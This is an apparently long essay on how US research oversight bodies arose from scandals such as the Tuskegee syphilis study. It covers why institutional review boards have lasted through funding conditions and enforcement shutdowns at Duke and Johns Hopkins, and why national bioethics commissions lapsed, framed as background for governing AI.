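# Oversight bodies created after research and technology scandals: what makes them last, what erodes them, and what this means for governing AI

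## How scandals produced research oversight

An oversight body is an organisation whose task is to review, investigate or restrain other people's research or technology. It may be a government office, a committee inside a university or hospital, or a panel of outside experts who can only advise. Governments have often created these bodies after public scandals. In the best-known case, newspapers reported in July 1972 that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years watching several hundred Black men in Alabama live and die with untreated syphilis. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required institutions that wanted federal health money to have local committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs), that must approve research on people before it starts. The Act also set up a national commission to work out the ethics of such research. The commission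 closed in 1978, but the boards still operate.

One statute, passed in response to one scandal, created both a body that lasted about four years and a type of body that has lasted fifty. The difference matters beyond medicine because governments are now setting up bodies to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) and presumably want to know whether those bodies will last.

"Scandal" describes only some of the events that led to these bodies. It fits Tuskegee, where officials did wrong and a reporter exposed them. But several of the bodies worth comparing with the IRB followed accidents, or public alarm about a technology that had not yet hurt anyone. One such accident involved thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. UMKC's *History of Research Ethics*, a university teaching page, credits that disaster with the US drug amendments of 1962, which made manufacturers prove that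 a drug works before selling it.

### The Tuskegee study and its exposure

In 1932 the Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began recording the natural course of untreated syphilis. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal agency that ran the study in its last years, lists 600 participants in its official chronology, *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, 399 with syphilis and 201 without. Researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and gave them free medical examinations, meals and burial insurance. Nobody obtained their informed consent. According to the CDC's *About The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*, the 399 already had late latent syphilis when the study began. The researchers did not infect anyone, but they withheld treatment. They did not offer penicillin,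 even though by 1943 it was the treatment of choice and was becoming widely available.

The Public Health Service had been publishing results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals since 1936. In 1966 Peter Buxtun, who tracked venereal disease cases for the service in San Francisco, overheard colleagues discussing the study, sent for the documents, and twice told his superiors that it was unethical. They more or less told him to get on with his own job, as Breed (2022) recounts in *Tuskegee syphilis exposé at 50*. Buxtun eventually gave the papers to a friend at the Associated Press, who passed them to a colleague, Jean Heller. Her story ran on 25 July 1972. At the start of that year, 74 of the untreated men were still alive. The officials she interviewed largely agreed with her, as the story shows in the Associated Press reprint, *AP exposes the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (2022). The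 doctor then in charge told her that withholding penicillin after the war had been a serious moral problem.

An insider had complained for six years without result, but the health department then acted within weeks. According to SNAC's archival guide *Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel* (2016), the department announced an outside panel on 24 August, led by Broadus Butler, the president of Dillard University. The panel advised stopping the study in October, and the department stopped it in November. The government settled a lawsuit by the men and their families for $10 million in 1974. The panel also had to judge whether the existing rules for protecting research subjects were adequate.

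### Review committees before 1972

The federal government already required ethics committees before the Tuskegee scandal, though Tuskegee is often credited with creating them. *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (Frankel, 1972) described how that requirement came about, and it appeared in February 1972, five months before Heller's story.

Frankel starts with the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a research hospital in Maryland that opened in 1953. In November of that year, NIH issued rules for what it called group consideration of clinical research. A committee had to review every project that used healthy volunteers, most of whom belonged to religious sects and served as a duty of their faith. Projects on patients were referred to the committee only if they were unusually hazardous or departed from accepted practice, because officials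 thought it intrusive to come between a doctor and a patient. The rules were limited, but until then, according to *Clinical Bioethics at NIH*, researchers had decided for themselves whom to recruit and whether to ask for consent.

The rules did not cover research that NIH funded elsewhere, in universities and hospitals, and most of those institutions had no rules of their own. In 1962, researchers at Boston University surveyed 86 departments of medicine, and 52 replied. Nine of those had a written procedure for clinical research, and only two of the nine procedures applied to clinical research in general.

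Two episodes made NIH officials uneasy about this. A surgeon at a university hospital transplanted an animal kidney into a patient without consulting anybody, which appalled James Shannon, the director of NIH. In 1963, doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained. The Public Health Service had partly funded the work. At a meeting of the service's advisory council in September 1965, one participant said that if the case came to court, the service would "look pretty bad" for having no system at all. Shannon told the same meeting that keeping the government out of trouble was the minor part of its responsibility, but people were evidently concerned about it.

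On 8 February 1966 the Surgeon General, who headed the service, ordered it to fund research on human beings only if the institution explained how a committee of the investigator's colleagues would review the project beforehand. The committee was to independently assess the subjects' rights and welfare, how the investigator would obtain consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits. In July the service simplified the paperwork by letting an institution cover all its projects with a single written promise, called an assurance. Frankel found that officials also hoped the change would lead institutions that set up a committee for federally funded work to send the rest of their research through it.

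Review committees were already common when the Tuskegee panel reported on the existing rules. The panel had given that question to a subcommittee under Jay Katz of Yale. By the spring of 1973, when Katz, Brown and colleagues answered it in *Report on Charge III*, more than 700 American institutions had review committees. The report cites a survey in which 85 per cent of the committees reviewed all clinical research at their institution, whoever funded it.

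In 1967 the Public Health Service extended prior review to research by its own staff, which on paper included the Tuskegee syphilis study. The study still ran for five more years, probably in part because the in-house rules were made for vetting new proposals, and it had begun in 1932. The rules did not require committees to keep reviewing a project after approval, and they left it to investigators to report problems.

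Committee review existed before the scandal, but it rested on an administrative order that a later Surgeon General could have withdrawn. After the scandal, the practice spread and Congress wrote it into law.

### What the panel asked for and what Congress passed

Katz and his colleagues wanted much more than that. They thought prior review by committee should continue but could not do the job alone. The federal standards were so vague that each committee had to decide for itself how much risk was acceptable and whom researchers could properly recruit, and since no committee published its decisions, they could not learn from one another. Nobody had devised an effective way to enforce the policy when institutions ignored it. The department in charge was also one of the country's largest sponsors of medical research, so it was poorly placed to judge impartially.

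Katz and colleagues therefore asked Congress for a permanent National Human Investigation Board, independent of the health department, with authority over at least all federally supported research on people, including military research. The board would write detailed rules for the local committees and set up an appeals process for disputes between investigators and committees. It would publish important decisions so that precedent could build up case by case, as it had in the common law. It would also devise no-fault insurance for subjects injured in research.

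Two senators had already responded to Tuskegee with bills in 1972. Hubert Humphrey's would have created a five-member board, appointed by the president, to review every planned medical experiment that was federally funded, with the power to go to court to stop one. Jacob Javits's would essentially have written the department's existing requirements into law.

Congress ended up closer to Javits's position. In the Hastings Center's *The Overlooked Father of Modern Research Protections*, the philosopher Carl Elliott blames this on the medical establishment, which fought any attempt at regulation. After Humphrey's bill failed, Senator Edward Kennedy, who had held hearings on Tuskegee, brought forward the bill that became the National Research Act. Elliott calls it a "watered-down political compromise", but also a significant improvement on what came before. Mark Rothstein and Leslie Wolf's *National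 Research Act at 50* (Hastings Center, 2024) says the sponsors first proposed a permanent commission but gave up permanence in negotiations. The final text passed the Senate 72 to 14 and the House 311 to 10, and President Nixon signed it on 12 July 1974.

The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-348* (1974) shows how far the compromise went. It created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, with eleven members chosen by the head of the health department. Exactly five had to have experience doing such research. The commission had 24 months for most of its work and up to 90 more days for a final report, and it was to dissolve thirty days after submitting that report. In practice, the work took until 1978. The commission could only make recommendations, but the department head had to publish each one within 60 days and then, within another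 180 days, decide whether to act on it or publish reasons for refusing. Most advisory committees get less than that. For the longer term, the Act provided for a standing advisory council, chaired by the same department head, but the department never set it up. The Act has no provisions for appeals, published decisions or compensation for injury.

The requirement for local boards takes up one short section. Any organization applying for a grant or contract under the Public Health Service Act for research on human subjects had to give assurances that it had established an "Institutional Review Board" to protect the subjects' rights. The health department had 240 days to write the regulations.

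Congress had told the temporary commission, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, to identify the basic ethical principles for research on people. The commission did so in the *Belmont Report* (1978), beginning with seven principles and reducing them to three. Respect for persons means, chiefly, informed consent. Beneficence means keeping risks low and benefits high. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that the poor and the captive do not carry the risks for everybody else. The syphilis study in Macon County, Alabama, is an obvious example of the unfairness this last principle is meant to prevent.

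### How the American system fits together

The health department revised its rules in 1981 to include the commission's recommendations. In 1991, about fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted the core of those rules as a shared regulation, the Common Rule, which applies to research they conduct or fund. The Food and Drug Administration enforces parallel rules for the research it regulates, and many boards follow both.

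The system works through federal funding. A university that wants a federal grant for research on people must file an assurance, a written promise to follow the Common Rule, and must have an IRB of at least five members. The board can approve a study or require changes before anyone takes part, and it can suspend or end the study if people are harmed. *Research Ethics From the Inside*, an article by a former IRB chair in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how one firm met the requirement. In 1994 an NIH grants office told the consulting firm that it could not have a small award without an IRB review. The firm had no IRB, so it formed one from six employees and an outside ethicist, who expected to disband once the grant came through. The firm kept the board in case other clients asked for reviews, which they eventually did.

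The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the health department, oversees all these boards. It registers them, receives the assurances and investigates complaints. The office is tiny. The sociologist Sarah Babb, in *Regulating Human Research*, found it on one floor of a suburban office block. It cannot set formal precedents, and lawsuits over IRB matters are rare because the Act gave injured subjects no right to sue under it. Babb compares this with France and Britain, where a researcher starting a clinical trial typically applies through a national system and is assigned a committee that the government coordinates. She calls the American arrangement a workaround, meaning that when organised opposition keeps the federal government from doing a job itself, it gets other institutions to do the job and pay for it.

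### Why the chance for reform is short

Reformers had tried before Tuskegee. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on a proposed national commission to study the ethics of biomedical advances, and the surgeon Owen Wangensteen wrote urging him to leave such matters to the people doing the work. "If we leave this matter alone, it will simmer down," he predicted, in a letter that Katz and his colleagues later reprinted. He was right for the next four years, although evidence of abuse was already in print. The anaesthetist Henry Beecher had published 22 examples of ethically dubious experiments in a leading medical journal in 1966. In the summer of 1972, Tuskegee reached the front pages as a case with survivors that nobody could defend, and legislators could no longer drop the subject without consequences.

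When there is no scandal, the people who must follow research rules usually have more political influence than the people the rules protect. The rules mainly protect future subjects, who do not yet know they will be subjects, and the men at Tuskegee did not know they were in an experiment at all. People in this position do not form associations. The burden of the rules falls on investigators, medical schools and sponsors, who deal with them every week and have professional bodies to speak for them. A scandal temporarily brings the unorganised side newspaper coverage and hearings.

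In 1973, Watergate competed with the research scandals for attention. Elliott reports that while Buxtun was testifying to the Senate, two men rushed into the room and cut off his testimony, and the woman beside him whispered that three of Nixon's closest aides had resigned. Over two years, the proposals shrank from a board that could obtain injunctions to a permanent commission, and then to a temporary one. Some of that was ordinary bargaining and would have happened anyway. The lopsided final votes suggest that in 1974 there was still enough attention to pass a law, though perhaps not a strong one.

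Later reforms had no comparable scandal behind them and moved slowly. In a comment published beneath the Hastings Center essay, the legal scholar Alexander Capron recalls that in 1981 a presidential commission recommended a common set of rules for all federal agencies and thought a task force could finish the job in 180 days. The rules, known as the Common Rule, took almost ten years. Nobody tried to revise them for another twenty years. The revision took six more, and by 2017 the agencies had dropped or scaled back most of the big changes because somebody objected to each one.

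These are a few American episodes from one field, so they support little more than a tendency. The 1966 order fits that tendency poorly. It went through after a smaller scandal in Brooklyn and some official worry about liability, without a national uproar on the scale of Tuskegee, and Shannon remembered hardly any opposition. Investigators may have accepted it because it left the reviewing to their own colleagues.

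### Three senses of durability

An oversight body can last in at least three senses, and the same body may last in one sense but not another. The simplest is survival, which means the body still exists. IRBs have survived. Rothstein and Wolf cite a government estimate that the United States had about 2,300 of them in 2023.

Capacity is whether the body has the staff, money and powers to act. OHRP survives, but when Babb visited, it had 22 employees to oversee more than ten thousand boards, including some abroad. It usually audited a board only after hearing of a problem.

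Effect is whether the body still changes the behavior of the people it oversees, and it is by far the hardest of the three to observe. For more than two decades after 1974, the IRBs met and approved research, and the volunteers who ran them generally took the ethics seriously. But they often paid little attention to what the regulations required of them, so Babb calls the period one of "approximate compliance". That changed only after new scandals and a wave of federal enforcement between 1998 and 2001. A body's effect can also outlast the body. The national commission has had no members since 1978, but review boards still apply its principles.

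## Why local review boards have lasted

By the late 1990s the boards had survived for 25 years on volunteer labour and very little supervision. A board has modest powers of its own, and most of the compulsion comes from outside it, at the last stage of a study's path through the system.

### From protocol to sanction

A researcher who wants to study people first writes a protocol describing whom the study will recruit, what will happen to them and how they will consent. Somebody at the institution then decides how much review the protocol needs. Some low-risk work, such as an anonymous survey, is exempt. In expedited review, the chair or one experienced member can approve other low-risk studies alone but cannot reject them. Riskier studies go to a board meeting, where more than half the members must be present, including at least one non-scientist.

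The health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (HHS, 2018) lists what the board must find before it approves a study. The researchers must keep risks as low as sound design allows, and the risks must be reasonable in relation to the likely benefits and the knowledge the study may produce. They must also choose subjects fairly and obtain consent. Where appropriate, they must monitor the data for signs of harm and protect people's privacy.

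The board rarely turns a study down, and must give written reasons if it does. Laura Stark, a sociologist who observed three boards at work, said that boards approve studies with modifications about 95 per cent of the time (Rubenstein, 2012, *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations*). A refusal is hard to get around because the institution's officials may not approve a study without the board's approval, though they may block one that the board has approved.

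Research can start only after the board approves it and the institution certifies the approval to the funding agency. Researchers need the board's agreement before they change anything, unless subjects are in immediate danger. The board reviews the study at least once a year, although the 2018 version of the rule drops this requirement for most low-risk studies and for those with only data left to analyse. If something unexpected puts people at risk, the institution must promptly inform its own officials, the funding agency, OHRP and the board, which can halt the study.

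The assurance keeps universities from ignoring these requirements, because without one they can receive no federal money for research on people. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) approves a single form of assurance, and according to its *Assurance Process FAQs*, other agencies that follow the Common Rule may rely on that form too. An agency that finds serious violations can cut off funding for one project or hold the violations against the institution's later applications. OHRP can also suspend the assurance, which stops every federally supported study on people at the institution, including studies that nobody has complained about. Cardiologists can lose their grants because of how a committee handled an asthma study, so deans and presidents have a reason to care how well the committee works.

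### How boards came to decide as they do

The rule leaves much to judgement, and the boards Stark observed for *Behind Closed Doors* (2011) relied on it heavily. They had no contact with one another but reached decisions in much the same way. Members came from different fields, and each tried to persuade the others by drawing on their own expertise. Stark calls these claims to knowledge warrants, and a decision depended partly on whose warrant the group found most convincing. Boards also followed their own past decisions, treating a new protocol as they had treated similar ones. The minutes then presented the outcome as the view of a single body.

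Stark traces this habit to the NIH research hospital and its 1953 rules on group consideration. A committee procedure could accommodate the very different institutes that shared the hospital, and it left researchers most of the discretion they were used to. The system's designers chose a review procedure over a code of ethical principles, which probably helped the boards last. A list of permitted and forbidden experiments would have needed constant amendment as medicine changed, whereas a committee can review gene therapy or online surveys without a change to the rules.

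### The shutdowns of 1998 to 2001

Until 2000 the federal overseer was the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), a small part of NIH. It could suspend an institution's assurance, but its staff seldom visited institutions. In June 1998 the health department's inspector general warned in *Institutional Review Boards* that the boards' effectiveness was in jeopardy because they reviewed too much, too quickly and with too little expertise, and hardly looked at a study again after approving it.

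Enforcement then rose sharply. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Human Research Subjects* (2000) counted one OPRR site visit between April 1997 and May 1998, and ten between June 1998 and March 2000. OPRR, which had 31 employees at the time, also examined documents from more than 140 other institutions and made seven institutions suspend some or all of their federally funded research.

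Duke University Medical Center was the best known of the seven. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999), OPRR staff visited in December 1998 and found meetings without a quorum, patchy records and little real review of studies already under way. The director of Duke's grants and contracts office sat on the board, along with an assistant director. OPRR asked for a plan to fix these problems, rejected two versions, and on 10 May 1999 barred the centre from enrolling research subjects. About 2,000 studies stopped, except for treatment that patients needed. Duke formed a twelve-member task force, which met OPRR officials in Maryland on 13 May, and OPRR lifted the ban the next day. The university had to set up a second board by 1 June and submit quarterly reports.

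OPRR's list of failings included no injuries to subjects, and the suspension disrupted some patients' care. One cardiologist had to send home a man with chest pains on the first day of an experimental treatment.

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Investigators found that the researchers had not fully informed him of the known risks. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to reform the boards, the lead researcher, James Wilson, had a large financial stake in a company that stood to gain from the trial. The university depended on the company for research money, had granted it exclusive licences and had waived parts of its own conflict-of-interest policy. Most of the people overseeing the trial were members of the university's faculty. They did not correct repeated departures from the protocol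 or failures to report harmful reactions.

The crackdown began before Gelsinger died. OPRR had shut Duke down four months earlier, and the health secretary, Donna Shalala, had decided in July 1999 to move the office out of NIH. The Institute for Progress presents the crackdown as a response to publicity about such deaths, which doesn't quite fit these dates, at least for Gelsinger. The inspector general's warning is a better candidate for what started the crackdown, and Gelsinger's death presumably made it harder to stop.

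The office was moved because NIH pays for much of the research that the office was supposed to police. A review quoted in *Shalala takes clinical trials oversight away from NIH but doubts remain* found that the link to NIH made the public more likely to think the office was biased towards research interests. OPRR staff told the reviewers that others within NIH had sometimes altered their policy recommendations before these reached the secretary. The Tuskegee panel had made much the same complaint about the whole health department in 1973. The new office, OHRP, opened in June 2000 under Greg Koski, according to *Astralcodexten IRB history error*, a blog post correcting a popular account of these years. It answered to the secretary's office instead of NIH, but it was still inside the department that funded the research.

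Its hardest case came a year later. Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician, volunteered for a Johns Hopkins study of how the airways relax. She inhaled hexamethonium, a chemical that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved for use in people, and died on 2 June 2001.

After its staff and outside experts spent three days at Hopkins in July, the Office for Human Research Protections (2001) reported their findings in a letter of 19 July. Nearly every step of the review process had failed. Neither the investigators nor the board had found the published evidence linking hexamethonium to lung damage, which a routine database search would have turned up. The board did not know that the supplier had labelled the chemical for laboratory use only. It approved the study without discussing it at a meeting, and the consent form called the chemical a "medication". The first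 subject to inhale it coughed and was short of breath for eight days. The investigators did not promptly report this, and they gave the chemical to more people before the symptoms had cleared; Roche was the third subject to inhale it.

The inspectors also found that a subcommittee settled most new protocols before the Hopkins boards met, and the boards did not discuss them. The medical school's boards had no minutes for 18 of their previous 21 meetings.

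OHRP suspended the assurance that same day. PBS's *Research Halt* reported that this affected $300 million of federal funding and 2,400 experiments with 15,000 patients and volunteers. Hopkins sent in a plan two days later, and OHRP restored the assurance with conditions on 22 July (Office for Human Research Protections, 2001). Only part of the research could resume within days, although the whole shutdown is often described as that short. A study stayed suspended until a full board had properly discussed it, unless one had already done so within the past year or the study qualified for expedited review. Hopkins also had to create another board, train its members and investigators, and report every month.

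Hopkins disputed the finding that its boards were not really reviewing studies, pointing out that it had described its procedures to OHRP in a written report in December 2000. OHRP replied that the report had not revealed the problem, and that it took a site visit, interviews and audiotapes of meetings to find it. This reflects badly on OHRP too, because it had the report for half a year and could not tell from it that the boards were not doing their job.

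### From volunteers to compliance staff

Before the shutdowns, a faculty member typically ran the board, usually unpaid, with one clerical assistant. The shutdowns made this arrangement look reckless. In 2000 the inspector general noted that Public Responsibility in Medicine and Research, an association for people who work on research ethics, had seen attendance at its annual meeting rise from about 900 to 1,300 in a year. On the first panel, an official from a medical centre that OPRR had visited spoke about the top ten compliance problems and how to avoid them.

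Babb argues that the government punished institutions without fully defining what compliance meant. Institutions therefore hired people who knew the rules and interpreted them as strictly as they could. By 2007, more than half of the respondents to a survey of the field had three or more full-time staff in their offices, and some had nine or more. A growing share of these staff held advanced degrees. They took over many decisions that faculty had once made, such as whether a study was exempt, and experienced staff joined the boards as voting members. Academics kept the majority on the boards and still debated the difficult cases.

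Babb calls the years after the shutdowns an era of hypercompliance. Research slowed so much that institutions came under pressure to speed up reviews, and from the mid-2000s the offices turned to software, standard forms and a finer division of labour. She thinks paid staff replaced volunteers because of how the federal government enforced the rules. Auditors cannot set ethical precedents, so they mostly check whether a board followed its procedures and can prove it. Full-time administrators are better at this work than professors who volunteer a few hours.

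### Federal money

The funding condition is the most likely main reason the boards have lasted. It is older than the Act of 1974 and has applied for as long as the boards have existed. It also explains where boards grew. Babb found that universities and medical centres with a lot of federally sponsored biomedical research increased their investment in board offices fastest, while liberal arts colleges, which had little federal money to lose, invested less. The consulting firm described in the previous section had no board until a grants office demanded one.

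Before 1998, however, OPRR rarely carried out its threat of suspension, and the boards survived anyway, in the loose form that Babb calls approximate compliance. So the condition alone seems enough to sustain a committee that costs almost nothing. Institutions spent serious money on their committees only when actual suspensions pushed them to.

The condition also doesn't explain why some institutions go further than it requires. The consulting firm eventually promised the government that its board would review all its research on people, whoever paid for it. The board's former chair recalls in Issues in Science and Technology that members had lobbied for wider coverage, and that departments without a seat began to ask for one once they saw that the board could delay their revenue.

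### No single office to close, no single budget to cut

Local review boards are hard to abolish because there are thousands of them in universities and hospitals, whereas an official can end an advisory commission by letting its charter lapse. Federal shutdowns give a rough test of how much this matters. In October 2025, the Michigan State University Human Research Protection Program (2025) announced that its boards were operating normally, though federal offices might be slow to answer. During an earlier shutdown, boards could not renew their registrations or their institutions' assurances because the federal Office for Human Research Protections was closed, according to Hospital Report's *Research, IRBs feel the shutdown squeeze*. Local boards can evidently manage for some weeks without the federal office, but these shutdowns were too short to show what would happen once assurances began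 to expire.

The current Common Rule generally requires a single board, rather than each site's own board, to review a study that runs at several American sites. Many institutions arrange this through a shared national system called SMART IRB, which Harvard helps to run. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion in research grants to Harvard in a dispute over governance and hiring, and the stop-work order covered the SMART IRB contract. Harvard Catalyst's *How Halt in Funding Hurts Efforts to Ensure Safety of Patients* explains that this disrupted oversight of studies at multiple sites. Centralising review removed duplicate work, but it also made oversight at many sites vulnerable to a single order.

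Decentralisation protects the boards only against the loss of a federal office. If the government repealed the requirement to have them, each institution would be free to close its own. Review boards have also lasted as a type of body, though not every individual board has survived. The inspector general estimated in 2000 that the country had 3,000 to 5,000 boards, while a more recent government figure is about 2,300. No complete register existed in 2000, so part of the apparent decline may reflect an error in the earlier estimate.

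The cost of the boards is also spread out. A 2007 survey that Babb cites put the median cost of running a board at an academic medical centre at $781,224 a year, most of it salaries. Congress never votes on that sum. Universities pay for their boards largely out of indirect costs, the share of each grant that covers overheads such as buildings and administration. The Institute for Progress objects that this hides the cost from everyone and shields boards from pressure to perform. That complaint is fair, but the hidden cost and lack of pressure also explain why nobody cuts the boards.

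This cause explains less about the early decades, when volunteers did the work and there was little cost to hide. By the time the boards had become expensive, institutions could no longer do without them. Funding them through indirect costs may also be less secure than it looks. COGR, an association of research universities, asked its members what would happen if the government paid a flat 15 per cent for indirect costs, and 80 per cent of those who responded expected to reduce administrative support for researchers. The respondents had an interest in the answer, though, and their forecast was about administrative support in general, not review boards specifically, which universities would have to keep in some form.

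### Lawsuits, disgrace and a new profession

Stark interprets the spread of review committees after 1966 partly as an effort by NIH to deflect lawsuits from itself to the institutions that did the research. If so, fear of liability helped create the boards. That fear seems less likely to explain why they have lasted, because people rarely sue over a board's decisions.

Fear of disgrace is a better-supported explanation. Elaine Freeman, who ran communications at Hopkins, told PR News (*Hopkins Death Triggers Institutional Crisis*) that the crisis was created by the government's response to Roche's death as well as by the death itself. At Duke, the cardiologist James Jollis worried that the ban would erode the confidence of patients and research partners. A board lets a university say it followed the accepted process, and Stark thinks this has gone so far that people now define ethical research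 as research a board has approved.

Review boards carried on after punishment became rare, which suggests that fear of punishment wasn't all that kept them going. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017) examined OHRP's compliance work from 2000 to 2015 and found a fall in new formal investigations that Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, describes as precipitous. Perhaps institutions remembered Hopkins and kept their boards because even a remote chance of losing $300 million justified the paperwork. But by then the boards also had a staff with its own reasons to keep them.

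The compliance profession has associations, training courses and, since 2001, an accrediting body that inspects an institution's whole programme for protecting subjects. The profession arrived too late to explain how boards survived their first 25 years, but it helps explain why they did not shrink back after the scare and why their reach grew. The historian Zachary Schrag (2009), in *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research*, dates the boards' growing assertiveness over the humanities and social sciences to the late 1990s. Babb attributes this expansion to institutions reading the rules more strictly, since the rules themselves had not changed. Some administrators later campaigned to relax the treatment of low-risk social research, so the staff did not always push for more control.

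Review boards have administrators who can organise to defend the system, whereas future research subjects do not organise. In April 2025 the health department dismissed the director of the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) and dissolved its advisory committee. *Rising Above Fear, Rutgers HRPP Trainer Rallies for OHRP* (Defino, 2025) describes how Michelle Watkinson, who trains board staff at Rutgers University, began a public campaign on LinkedIn, including an infographic, to defend the office. One trainer has little political influence, but she belongs to an occupation that hardly existed in 1974.

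### Other users of the approval

More agencies have adopted the Common Rule since the first group did so in 1991. AmeriCorps (2022), the federal agency for volunteer service, proposed to adopt the text almost fifty years after Tuskegee, and its version entered the Code of Federal Regulations in October 2024 (*Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, 2024). Boards had lasted 17 years without a common rule, so they did not need one at the start. But the rule does make the system hard to change, because by 2000, 17 agencies had to agree to any change. NIH gave this as its reason for not carrying out many of the inspector general's reforms. The same obstacle would presumably slow anyone who wanted to weaken the rule.

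Drug regulation gives boards a second legal basis, independent of grants. Since 1981 the FDA has required board review for clinical research on the products it regulates, whoever pays, so a company without federal grants still needs a board's approval to test a drug it wants to sell. Commercial boards, which charge a fee, do much of this reviewing. The FDA also inspected far more boards than OPRR did, making 336 routine visits in fiscal year 1999.

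Most prominent medical journals also require board approval, and the consulting firm's former chair writes that it is now difficult to publish, renew funding or find partner organisations without it. These demands arose after the boards already existed, so they matter more for the boards' future. If Congress dropped the funding condition, a medical school would still need a board for its drug trials and publications, but a department that runs unfunded surveys might soon do without one.

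### Do boards last because they suit institutions?

Critics of the boards can accept this explanation and conclude that money, accreditation, journals and the fear of disgrace would keep a board in place whether or not it protected anybody. The Institute for Progress argues that boards have become offices that shield their institutions from penalties, and that inspections in the late 1990s encouraged this by focusing on minor procedural lapses.

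The Hopkins boards issued approvals and satisfied funders for years while discussing hardly any protocols at their meetings, which partly supports the critics. But the inspections also found problems beyond paperwork. In one case the inspector general describes, a board had failed to review a study's recruitment methods, which included a document on how to win over reluctant people. The researchers contacted some people so many times after they refused that those people complained to the government. Even a procedural requirement such as a quorum could have mattered in the Roche case, because a full board might have asked what hexamethonium does to the lungs.

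Babb partly answers the charge that boards exist only for appearances. Universities already had cheap volunteer committees that served that purpose, and they would not have replaced them with something so expensive if appearances were all they needed. The spending gave universities the ability to pass an audit, so it had a practical purpose, but that purpose may still have been to protect the university.

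Some boards have acted against their institution's interests. A law firm whose client had polluted a town's water hired the consulting firm to do a study. The consulting firm's board thought the study was designed to understate the harm to residents. It worked to strengthen the design, and the law firm cancelled the contract. This account comes from the board's own chair, but it is hard to see what the consulting firm gained. The University of Rochester's motive is less clear. After a healthy volunteer died there in 1996, the university began to require every investigator to pass an exam on research ethics, which no federal rule demanded. It may have wanted to protect future volunteers or its own reputation.

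How boards spend their time would be better evidence, because the two explanations predict different things about it. Auditors read minutes and files, but subjects are more likely to benefit if someone checks what researchers tell them. The Common Rule lets a board observe the consent process or send someone to do it. In 2000 the inspector general found that boards knew little about what happened when people gave consent, and that many gave low priority to reviewing ongoing studies. These findings favour the critics, though well-meaning boards might neglect the same things if they were overloaded.

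Another test is how institutions oversee research when no outside body can punish them for neglecting it. Babb's contrast between medical centres and liberal arts colleges doesn't provide this test, because medical centres have both more federal money and more dangerous research. Either fear of losing the money or concern for participants would lead them to spend more on review. A fair comparison needs studies of equal risk at institutions that receive very different amounts of federal money.

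The most direct evidence of whether the boards protect people would come from measuring harm to subjects. Because the suspensions came at different times, a researcher could compare changes in injuries and in subjects' understanding of consent forms at Duke or Hopkins with changes at similar centres that the inspectors never visited. If the new boards and staff protected people, the suspended institutions should have improved more. The inspector general found in 1998 that neither the boards nor the health department paid much attention to measuring whether the boards worked. Some of the data exist because the Common Rule requires institutions to keep reports of injuries to subjects, but institutions may discard these three years after a study ends.

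## Why national ethics commissions and advisory bodies lapsed

The federal government created eight national ethics commissions between 1974 and 2009 to advise on ethical questions in medicine and research, and all eight have closed. *Building the Next Bioethics Commission* (Capron, 2017) lists seven of them, including one that Capron ran as executive director. The eighth was the Ethics Advisory Board, which belonged to the health department. A university that closes its review board loses its federal money for research on people, but a president or a Congress loses nothing comparable by letting a commission close.

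| Body | Founder | Powers | Active | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission | Congress, 1974 | Recommend; the health secretary had to respond | 1974–78 | Its term ran out |
| Ethics Advisory Board | Health secretary, 1978 | Advise; IVF research needed its review to get federal money | 1978–80 | The department disbanded it |
| President's Commission | Congress, 1978 | Recommend; any federal agency had to respond | 1980–83 | Its term ran out after a three-month extension |
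| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | Congress, 1985 | Report to Congress | 1988–89 | Its parent board deadlocked and its term ran out |
| Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments | President Clinton, 1994 | Investigate and report | 1994–95 | It finished its report |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission | President Clinton, 1995 | Advise | 1996–2001 | It expired |
| President's Council on Bioethics | President George W. Bush, 2001 | Advise and publish | 2001–09 | It closed in the next president's first year |
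| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues | President Obama, 2009 | Advise | 2010–16 | It closed in his last months in office |

The last US national ethics commission met for the final time in August 2016, and no later president appears to have set up another. Scholars in the national academies of science and medicine urged President Biden to do so in 2022. He did not want one, according to the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bring Back the President's Council on Bioethics*, an appeal to revive George W. Bush's council.

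### What the National Commission achieved in four years

The best account of the early bodies is the Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), which three senators requested when Congress was considering another commission. By its account, the National Commission worked fast. It hired 16 staff in its first year, and its members met almost every month. It issued its first report, on research involving fetuses, in May 1975, and by July the health department had turned the recommendations into regulations. Its reports on prisoners and children also led to regulations. *What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook-Deegan, 2017) credits the commission with the template for today's federal rules, which combine board review with informed consent, although committee review was older.

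The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the speed to the health secretary's duty to accept each recommendation or publish reasons for refusing. That duty may explain slightly less in the case of the report on fetuses, because the National Research Act had also barred the department from funding most research on living fetuses, before or after an abortion, until the commission reported. Researchers therefore had their own reason to want a quick answer.

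After the commission closed, the department began to ignore its duty to respond to the commission's recommendations. The commission had recommended protections for people living in mental institutions. The department proposed regulations but broke the law by never finishing them. Capron argues that this happened because only Congress could make an agency respond, and once a commission has closed, nobody is left to complain to Congress that a response is late.

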